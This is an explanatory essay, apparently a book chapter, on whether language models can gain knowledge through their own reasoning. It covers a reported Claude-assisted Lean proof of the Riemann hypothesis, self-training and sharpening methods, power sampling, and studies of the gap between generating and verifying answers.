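A striking recent deduction is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The hypothesis gives the tightest possible control over how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

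The theorem followed from a few lines of text that models and mathematicians both had, yet nobody could derive it for 167 years. People learned something on 20 November, so deduction can add knowledge.

But Claude did not work unaided. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate over the whole numbers a method that had already worked in a simpler setting. But Alpöge chose the simpler setting. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work to the right analogous situation, after which Claude pulled ahead. The announcement's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, so the pair also had help from a competitor's result.

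The value of the steering is hard to measure. A good hint supplies accessible information because it rules out most of the possibilities that would otherwise have to be searched. Mutual information gives the steering a value of zero, because the axioms already settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and so leave no uncertainty for a hint to reduce. It would also give a value of zero to all the number theory done since 1859, so it is the wrong measure here.

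An earlier result comes closer to unaided discovery. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that someone had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found something new about the same function along the way. It recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Alpöge and a colleague then examined them, while another staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version. People mostly judged a result that already existed, whereas in November one of them had helped choose the route.

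### Does a proof checker add information?

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof step, applies a fixed list of rules. If the model knows those rules and has the whole proof in front of it, the kernel's verdict follows from what the model already has and adds no mutual information. In the previous section's notation, I(X; S | Z) = 0. Clicking a button in a web application can add information, because the software's behavior may depend on facts the model never had.

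The kernel adds error-free computation. Rubinstein ran a second, independently written kernel over the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the main results depend. A model that checked them itself, with an error rate of one in a million, would have about a 23 percent chance of checking them all without a mistake. The Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem.

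A kernel also does not share the model's blind spots, so it counts as an external signal even when its output would give an ideal reader no new information. The results of a loop that uses a kernel are therefore not evidence of what a model does alone. They do suggest that a closed loop is most likely to fail in long derivations, where small errors accumulate.

If the model has only rough knowledge of the rules, the verdicts also teach it the rules, which gives it information in the ordinary sense. A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it, so experts read the definitions by hand. Maier notes that, as of 22 November, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge. Five days after the release, Anthropic staff working with Claude posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked. Shorter proofs may provide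 some of the missing understanding.

### Training a model on what it derives

Writing a derivation in one conversation does not change a model's parameters. In the next conversation, the model starts again from the axioms unless someone supplies the derivation or trains the model on it.

Deductive closure training, which Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model on statements it derives itself. The model starts from a set of seed statements and writes further statements that follow from them or contradict them. It then estimates how likely each one is to be true and trains on the most probable consistent set. The seeds can come from a trusted source, in which case the method can update the model, or from the model itself, which makes the process a closed loop. In the closed-loop version, accuracy at judging claims on CREAK, a collection of common-sense statements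 about people and things, rose by 12 percent.

The selection step matters because a contradiction implies every statement in ordinary logic, and a language model trained on internet text will hold some contradictory claims. The deductive closure of its claims would therefore include everything, true and false. To choose which claims to give up, the model has to judge how probable they are, using the same parameters that hold the errors. If it is confident of a false premise, training on the consequences spreads the mistake to questions it might otherwise have answered correctly.

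In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage, writes out its implications, trains on them, and then answers questions without the passage. The model learned much more this way than by training on the passage alone. But the best version had already been rewarded for writing implications that led to correct answers, so both the facts and the measure of success came from outside the model.

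Neither method raises the mutual information between the parameters and the world beyond what the seeds and the model already contained. But the model can use that information more quickly. It can immediately give a conclusion that once took a page of reasoning, then use it as a premise to reach more distant conclusions.

### Where more thinking cannot help

A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, or about 23.7 bits of uncertainty. If a machine drew the numbered balls after the model's training text ended, the result is independent of the model's parameters. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information is then zero for every set of rules V, so a more powerful predictor does no better. As with a birthday the model never saw, reasoning cannot make one answer more likely than another.

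The model could work out the result if a computer program had made the draw and the model had both the code and the starting number. The draw would then be a long calculation, much like the islanders' puzzle. Many ordinary questions require both a fact and a calculation. A model that has a person's date of birth can use simple arithmetic to work out that the person was born on a Tuesday, even if that was never written down. Without the date, it has about a one in seven chance of guessing the weekday.

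## What does sharpening do to a model's answers?

A model may seldom write the right answer even when, unlike in the lottery case, its parameters favour it. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes how this can happen when the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong answer but less probable than all the wrong answers combined, so a random draw is usually wrong. Sharpening, which shifts probability toward high-scoring answers, can correct this, and Huang and colleagues worked out when it succeeds and how much sampling it takes.

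### The model's own score as a reward

A self-reward is a score for an answer that depends on nothing but the model. It might be the model's verdict when a prompt asks it to grade the answer, or the share of its other samples that reach the same result. Huang and colleagues mostly use the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole response:

r(y | x) = log P(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is a complete response and P is the base model. This reward is easy to analyse, but it helps only if responses with high probability under P also tend to be right.

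A fully sharpened model puts all its probability on the response with the highest self-reward. Training rarely gets that far, so the formal definition requires only that the model put at least 1 − δ of its probability on that response, for all but a fraction ε of questions.

Sharpening can also stop partway. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between the two is the tilted distribution:

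P_β(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × exp(r(y | x) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the values on the right still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. A smaller β makes the reward count for more. When the reward is the log-probability, exp(r/β) equals P raised to the power 1/β, and the formula becomes

P_β(y | x) ∝ P(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

So β = 1 squares every probability and β = 1/3 raises each to the fourth power. As β approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches one.

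### An algebra question and a geometry question

Suppose a model can answer an algebra question with seven different texts. The correct one has probability 0.30, so the model gets the question right 30 percent of the time. One wrong text has probability 0.20, and the other five have 0.10 each.

Now take a geometry question with nine possible texts. Three of them reach the correct answer by different methods, with probability 0.15 each. One wrong text has 0.30 and five others have 0.05 each. The model gets this question right 45 percent of the time. Sharpening with β = 1 does the following:

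| Question | Texts | Probability of each | Squared | Total share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 correct | 0.30 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Algebra | 1 wrong | 0.20 | 0.04 | 22% |
| Algebra | 5 other wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 28% |
| Geometry | 3 correct | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 40% |
| Geometry | 1 wrong | 0.30 | 0.09 | 53% |
| Geometry | 5 other wrong | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 7% |

Accuracy on the algebra question rises from 30 to 50 percent without any outside help. On the geometry question it falls from 45 to about 40 percent, while the most common wrong text rises from 30 to 53 percent. Stronger sharpening increases both effects. With the fourth power, accuracy reaches 79 percent on the algebra question and drops to 16 percent on the geometry question.

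Sharpening strengthens whatever ranking the model has, right or wrong. The correct geometry answer loses because its probability is split among three texts, none of which is the most likely. The result is worse when the model rates a false answer as more likely than the true one. On the Volvo question, Gemma gave "BMW" about 63 times the probability of "Volvo", and squaring the probabilities raises that ratio to about 4,000.

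Sharpening would favor the correct answer to the geometry question if the self-reward were instead the logarithm of the total probability of all texts that share a final answer. The correct texts would then each score log 0.45 and the leading wrong text would score log 0.30, so sharpening with β = 1 would raise the probability of the correct answer from 45 to 66 percent. This change would not help with the Volvo question, where the wrong answer scores highest under both rewards.

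### Easy to score, hard to find

A model can score a response in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but it may have to search for the response with the highest score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, and each additional token multiplies that number by 50,000.

The usual shortcut for finding a model's most probable text is greedy decoding, which can miss it because it takes the most probable token at each step. Suppose a solution opens with "Factor" with probability 0.44 or "Expand" with probability 0.56. "Factor" has only one possible continuation, so that complete text has probability 0.44. "Expand" has two equally likely continuations, so each complete text has probability 0.28. Greedy decoding starts with "Expand" and ends with one of the less probable texts.

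Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so, as with the formula-testing problem in Cook's theorem, few people expect a fast general method to exist. They construct simple models that can sample and score quickly, but whose most probable response solves an NP-hard problem called maximum cut, which is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The early tokens of a response assign each point to a group by coin toss, and the ending is most probable after the split that cuts the most links. The most probable answer of an ordinary trained model may be much easier to find.

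Greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response once sharpening has raised that response above half of the total probability. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1. If the product is above one half, each token's probability given the tokens before it must also be above one half, which makes it the most probable token at that step. In the example, squaring gives the "Factor" text 0.1936 and the other two 0.0784 each. After rescaling, "Factor" has 55 percent, so greedy decoding finds it.

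### How many samples it takes

The simplest way to look for the top response is best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It works only if the top response is among the draws. If that response has probability p, then ln(1/ρ)/p samples are enough to keep the chance of missing it below ρ. For the algebra question, where p = 0.30, ten samples bring that chance under 5 percent. But a 200-token solution in which each token has probability 0.95 given the earlier ones has a probability of only about 0.000035, so the same guarantee takes about 85,000 samples.

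Coverage is the amount of probability that the base model gives to the responses one wants from it. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient that averages, over questions, the reciprocal of the top response's probability. Writing y* for the top response:

C = average over x of 1 / P(y* | x)

A high coefficient C means poor coverage, and a few difficult questions can dominate it. If the top response has probability 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.001 on the other half, C is about 500. Good coverage does not guarantee good answers, because the coefficient is based on the model's most probable response, which may be wrong. A looser version counts every response nearly as probable as the top one, which makes the coverage requirement more realistic for long texts.

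They then ask how many samples any sharpening method needs if all it can do is draw responses and look up their probabilities. Let m be the total number of samples over all training questions, ε the share of questions on which the method may fail, and |Π| the number of candidate models it chooses among. For some families of models, every method needs at least

m ≳ C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

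up to a constant factor. The number grows almost in proportion to the coverage coefficient, and halving the tolerated failures roughly quadruples it. A method that can decide question by question when to stop sampling does better, since its requirement grows with 1/ε and not with 1/ε².

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given texts. In the SFT version of sharpening, the model runs best-of-N on each training question and then trains on the winners. This moves the cost of searching into training, so that the finished model can give a good answer in one attempt. With ρ as the allowed chance that the whole procedure fails, it needs

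m = O(C × log(|Π|/ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δε²))

For a fixed δ, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so no method of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

The other version adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the self-reward in place of the human. Its basic form draws just two responses to each question. Training then raises the probability of one relative to the other in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Leaving out logarithms, the number of samples grows as

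m ~ C_conc / (γ²δ²ε²)

C_conc is a stricter coverage measure, never smaller than C. With a margin of γ, the top response must be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other. On the algebra question, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 give γ = 0.5. If the second response had probability 0.29, γ would be about 0.034 and the number of samples would be about 210 times larger. A small margin does not affect the SFT version, which only has to sample both responses and keep the one with the higher score.

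In return, the RLHF version can explore when training adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. The requirement then depends on the complexity of the model family instead of on coverage. Huang and colleagues give a family with d features in which this requirement grows only polynomially with d, while the SFT version's can grow exponentially. They call the example stylised because anyone who knew such a model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them.

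Sharpening a model through training also requires an architecture that can express the sharpened model, whereas best-of-N does not. In one constructed case with two-token responses, no setting of the parameters gives the top response more than half of the probability.

### Picking the most probable of fifty answers

Huang and colleagues tested whether probable answers are good answers, using six small open models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The six tasks were grade-school maths, harder competition maths, true-or-false logic questions, and college-level multiple choice in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model wrote 50 responses to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest probability.

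Choosing the best of 50 samples by self-reward beat a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, winning for at least one model on every task and on at least one task for every model, so many combinations may have shown no gain. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Correct responses also tended to have higher probability than incorrect ones, so the self-reward carried some information about quality.

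In some cases accuracy fell as N grew. One cause was that some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B on some tasks, were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide. Another was that best-of-N tends to select short responses. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, 28 times that of the 200-token solution above, even though the model gave each token in the longer text a much higher probability. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on grade-school maths problems this way, because models do worse at maths when they skip the working. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the response generally gave larger gains, as did choosing the most common final answer.

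The researchers also report that nearly every question had at least one correct response among the 50. This suggests good coverage on the maths tasks but means little for the others, because someone guessing at random among four options would almost certainly hit the right one in 50 tries.

They then tried the SFT version on the four combinations that had looked most promising. Accuracy rose relative to the original model's greedy answers in all four:

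| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | competition maths | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | logic | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | grade-school maths | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | competition maths | 8.9% |

These figures come from the best points reached during training, so they are somewhat high. Phi-3.5-Mini did not fully match the original model's best-of-50 result, and Mistral spent about 90 percent of its training recovering from an initial drop.

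### Training on unchecked code

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) do not score answers at all in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then trained the model on those solutions without running the programs or comparing them with correct ones. The only filter removed empty responses and one-line stubs.

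Training on ordinary samples of its own output would only have taught the model to imitate itself, but the researchers changed how it picked tokens when generating these samples. They shifted the temperature, a setting T that raises each token's probability to the power 1/T. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes the most probable token more likely. They also limited the model to picking from the most probable tokens.

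All six models improved on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five is.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
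| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

For the Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1. If training had only concentrated each model on its most likely solution, its five attempts would have become more alike and pass@5 would have gained less. Scores improved most on the harder problems. On the hardest group, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 18.3 to 33.6 percent.

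Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the variable name that a half-written condition requires. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable, such as when the model chooses between a loop and a recursive function. Suppose the model gives the right token at each lock a 90 percent probability and spreads the rest evenly over 100 wrong ones. It then gets all the locks right in a program with 50 of them about 0.5 percent of the time. If the model keeps only the ten most probable tokens, the right token's probability rises to 99 percent, and the model gets all 50 locks right 61 percent of the time. At a fork, the same truncation removes unlikely tokens but leaves the reasonable ones.

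Truncation while the model answers has part of the same effect. But the same temperature then applies to every token, and a setting high enough to explore the forks also brings back errors at the locks. Training on the altered samples makes the model itself more reliable at the locks, so it can answer at a higher temperature without making errors there. Qwen3-30B-Instruct showed this pattern. After training, it put less probability on unlikely tokens overall, yet kept more candidates available when the temperature went up.

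Adjusting the original model's temperature made little difference. Its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 percent, and the trained version scored 11.8 points above the best setting. But the sweep mostly varied temperature, and a more elaborate way of choosing tokens might have closed more of the gap.

A stress test suggests that the correctness of the samples hardly matters. The test raised the sampling temperature to 2 and removed the truncation. About 62 percent of the samples contained no extractable code, and some drifted into gibberish in several languages. At the best of the settings tried, training on them still raised pass@1 from 42.4 to 48.1 percent and pass@5 from 53.5 to 64.0 percent. The model can't have learned new algorithms from that material, so it more plausibly became better at using the ones it had.

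The method may not generalize well. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's raw outputs can lower performance, but that results improve across several domains when the model first filters those outputs with its own checks.

### Sampling from a power of the distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen without training. They aim to sample from what they call the power distribution, P^α, with α = 4. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/3.

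The power distribution sharpens complete texts, whereas sampling at temperature 1/4 sharpens each token separately, although both involve a fourth power. In the "Factor" and "Expand" example, which resembles one in the paper, "Factor" has a 38 percent chance under low-temperature sampling with an exponent of 2, because the comparison is between 0.44² and 0.56². Under the power distribution its chance is 55 percent, because the probabilities of the two "Expand" texts are squared separately before being added. The power distribution can therefore favour an opening that looks less likely but leads to a more probable complete text.

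Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, since rescaling it would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which reaches a target distribution through many small random changes. The model drafts 192 tokens, and the procedure picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts the rewrite with probability

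min(1, [P(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α × q(new | old)])

where q is the chance of proposing one text from the other. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some rewrites more readily than others. After ten such rounds, the model drafts the next 192 tokens, and the rewriting starts again over the whole text so far. On average this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as writing one answer.

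On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results came close to those of reinforcement learning that uses correct answers:

| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling also beat reinforcement learning on a coding benchmark, though the reinforcement learning had used only maths problems. Low temperature alone, which needs no extra computation, accounts for 60 to 80 percent of each gain in the table. With many attempts per problem, power sampling's success rate on MATH500 converged with the base model's. Power sampling made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

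Later work disputes how much of this is due to the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not reach that distribution with a realistic amount of compute. At high α, the Markov chain mostly accepts changes that make the text more probable, then gets stuck. Power-SMC, a faster alternative, writes 64 drafts in parallel and copies the promising ones, but by the end the drafts shared only six distinct beginnings. The samplers in effect search for probable text, and simpler searches do about as well. On Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 70.6 percent on MATH500, compared with 70.0 percent for a method that keeps the four most probable of 16 drafts every 64 tokens.

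Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more faithfully. With this training, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than with any other method, reaching 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 41.0 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 75.4 and 35.1 with low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini did worse than with Power-SMC on MATH500 (43.6 percent against 46.6) but slightly better on the science questions (29.2 against 28.0). The untuned Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving very short answers, the same bias that hurt GPT-3.5 in the best-of-50 tests. Raising probabilities to the fourth power makes a text that was 28 times as probable as another about 600,000 times as probable. The cruder samplers may therefore have worked partly because they did not match the power distribution closely.

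Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) also increased the number of problems that the instruction-tuned Qwen model solved at least once over many attempts, so some solutions that it had rarely written became more likely. Larger values of α reduced this number.

Other follow-ups are more favourable. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, gets better results from the sampler by starting its rewrites where the next token is most uncertain. *Sharpen Without Search* trains models toward their own power distribution and reports gains of up to 23.0 points on MATH500. A single answer from the trained model beat the published result for power sampling with 64 candidates by 2.4 points. Even a model that had already been trained on verified answers gained 4.4 points, though lowering its temperature had no effect.

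Sharpening can make consensus answers worse. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined power sampling with consensus, which for maths and physics meant taking the final answer with the most support among eight samples. They weighted each sample as the power distribution with α = 4 would, which lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent on olympiad-style maths, below the 21.5 percent it scored with a single sample.

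On a typical problem in the main analysis, sharpening raised the correct answer's share of the probability from 43.3 to 46.4 percent. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from leading it by 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2. An ordinary vote benefits when several different solutions reach the same answer, and sharpening single texts discards that agreement.

They also point out that the same exponent affects problems very differently. When all the sampled texts are about equally probable, α = 4 changes little, but when one is far more probable than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight. They fix this by ranking the samples within each problem and capping the bonus for the highest ranks. This removed the large losses, and the worst result was about one point below an unweighted vote.

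Sharpening also has limits on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's power sampling on three base models. It gained only 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500 over sampling at temperature 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and its answers were more likely to end in repetition or without a final result.

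Reinforcement learning with correct answers, by contrast, raised the same Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 AIME problems. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of positions and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. The base model could therefore write most of a good solution, but it did not rank the right token first at the few positions that mattered. One of these was the opening word. Making the base model begin every solution with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent.

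## Why can a model recognise an answer that it fails to produce?

When the self-reward is the model's own verdict on an answer, it is sometimes a better guide than how often the model writes that answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, built a measure on this difference, the generation-verification gap. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model score each one, and discarded the answers with low scores:

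gap = (average quality of the answers kept) − (average quality of all the answers)

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Filtering 100 answers this way leaves 45 right and 15 wrong, so accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent, a gap of 25 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would stay at 50 percent. On the Volvo question, Gemma was slightly more likely to accept "BMW" than "Volvo", so filtering would make its answers slightly worse.

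A training loop then teaches the model to imitate the answers it kept. If the imitation is accurate to within an error ε, the improvement in that round is within ε of the gap. If the gap is zero, the model only imitates itself. The gap is also zero when every sample gives the same answer, however good the judge is.

A model can judge answers fairly accurately without being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three of Google's FLAN-T5 models to write a sentence using given words, such as "dog", "frisbee" and "catch". The same model then judged whether the sentence used them all correctly. The smallest model wrote an acceptable sentence 27 percent of the time and judged correctly 42 percent of the time. For the largest, the figures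 were 60 and 66 percent. Pang and colleagues conclude that evaluating is easier than generating, but a judge that always answered "no" would have been correct for about 73 percent of the smallest model's sentences.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models judged their own solutions with 60 to 80 percent accuracy, yet broke more answers than they fixed when they revised based on those judgments. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the model flags 15 of the 20 wrong ones but also 25 of the right ones. Its judgments are 70 percent accurate, but revising the flagged answers puts 25 right answers at risk to fix at most 15 wrong ones.

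### Does the gap grow with scale?

A model that is already right 99 percent of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. They tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had been through only pre-training, the first stage of training on text. When the models reasoned before scoring a maths solution from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models had little or no gap under most judging methods.

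Strengthening only the judge widened the gap between recognising and producing an answer, while strengthening only the generator narrowed it, because the generator's errors became harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also found this effect on errors. In self-critique the same model generates and judges, so the gap widens only if the model's judgement improves faster than its errors become subtler.

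The results also varied with how the model was asked for its verdict. On maths, Qwen-2 72B had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three ways of judging, and 3.65 points when only the answers that passed all three were kept. This pattern would appear if the model had several separate traces of the right answer and each prompt drew on different ones.

Later work found that the trend does not carry over to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks and compared the accuracy of accepted answers with the accuracy of all answers. Judging their own answers helped older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 somewhat, but gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models almost no gain.

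Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older families. If they are right, the newer models can still judge answers, but a separate critique repeats checks they made while writing the first answer. This is probably only a partial explanation, since reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

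The gap also varies greatly with the task. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid:

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

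Davidson and colleagues argue that researchers have used one name for at least three kinds of gap. The computational, factual and aesthetic gaps they distinguish have different sources.

### Computational gaps

Checking a finished sudoku takes one look along each row, column and block, but solving one can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the grid. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning in general as a similar search for a path through a network of statements. Checking a solution is easier than writing one because the model only has to test the steps in front of it, not choose a chain of valid steps that reaches the goal.

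*MathConstraint* (2026) found a related difference in recent models, which were right about whether a problem had a solution more often than they could construct a valid one. Each problem requires a model to decide whether any arrangement satisfies a set of constraints and to give an example if one does. Part of the difference is luck, because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly but almost never a full arrangement.

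A quick check lets a model recognise answers it fails to produce only if the model uses that check. A matrix product can be checked quickly by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. A model that recomputes the whole product instead is as likely to make a mistake when checking as when solving. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on matrix multiplication than on sudoku and maths problems. They explain this by saying that a matrix product has no quick check, but this overlooks the method above.

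A critic can contribute most on computational problems, because it can judge an answer by the rules in the question without having the answer stored. It still has to apply those rules correctly, and Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed at sudoku because their training text contained many checked maths solutions but few checked sudokus. The critic may also fail on harder problems. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, report that a model could not catch its own errors alone but could when it saw the reference solution. Repeated checking and revision without the reference solution raised the verifier's scores but not accuracy. The reference solution reduces a hard check to a comparison, but it is an external signal.

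### Factual gaps

Recalling a stored fact involves no calculation, so something else must explain why a model can recognise a fact that it fails to produce. To name the cure for an invented disease, a model has to choose each token from its whole vocabulary, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong, whereas confirming the cure only requires a choice between "true" and "false". This is consistent with statistical learning theory, in which learning to tell correct input-output pairs from incorrect ones generally takes less data than learning to generate the correct ones.

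Davidson and colleagues used invented facts to test whether the abilities to recognise and to produce an answer appear at different times in training. They wrote 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. For each fact they wrote ten paraphrases, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali." They trained models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), each at two sizes, about 3 to 4 billion and 11 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained only these sentences and no test questions.

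After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the model to name the cure, to judge the right cure and to judge a wrong one. The verification score averaged its accuracy on the two judgements, so a model that accepted everything would score 50 percent. They also asked each judging question in two forms, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", to offset a tendency to say yes. They used control questions to check that the model had not started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria.

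In all four model families and at both sizes, the models learned to verify answers before they learned to generate them. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which developers usually monitor, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts. Their ability to judge those facts, which had developed first, declined more slowly and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer.

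In another test, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, which arises because the new sentences don't state that the old answer is wrong. A critic in this state would approve either answer, so it could not detect an outdated fact.

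### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Companies do not disclose what their leading models trained on, so Davidson and colleagues used press coverage as a stand-in. They collected data from 2002 to 2024 on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which get heavy coverage, NBA basketball scores, which get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which get very little. They asked models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families to state each value, and to judge whether the true value and an altered one were correct.

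The models could neither state nor judge the value when coverage was thin. With more coverage they could judge it but not reliably state it, and with the most coverage they could do both. They could do both for earlier years in the better-covered datasets, but not fully for any year of lottery numbers.

For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80 percent of the time and rejected an altered one 88 percent of the time. If those rates also applied to its own answers, it would keep 46 of every 100 and flag the rest as doubtful. Of those 46, 40 would be right, an accuracy of 87 percent compared with 50 percent for all its answers. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the scores were altered at random, whereas the model's own errors are scores it finds plausible.

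The critic is much less useful when the model cannot propose the right score. Given 100 possible scores, a critic with these rates would accept about 12 wrong ones and usually the right one too. It could settle a dispute between two people who remember the game differently, but it could not find the score by itself.

This may help explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts had enough coverage for models to learn both to recognise and to produce them. But the largest Qwen-2 model missed 59 percent of the questions, so it must have lacked many of the facts. The tests also differ in that Davidson and colleagues always supplied the right answer once, while Song's judge saw only the answers the model had sampled.

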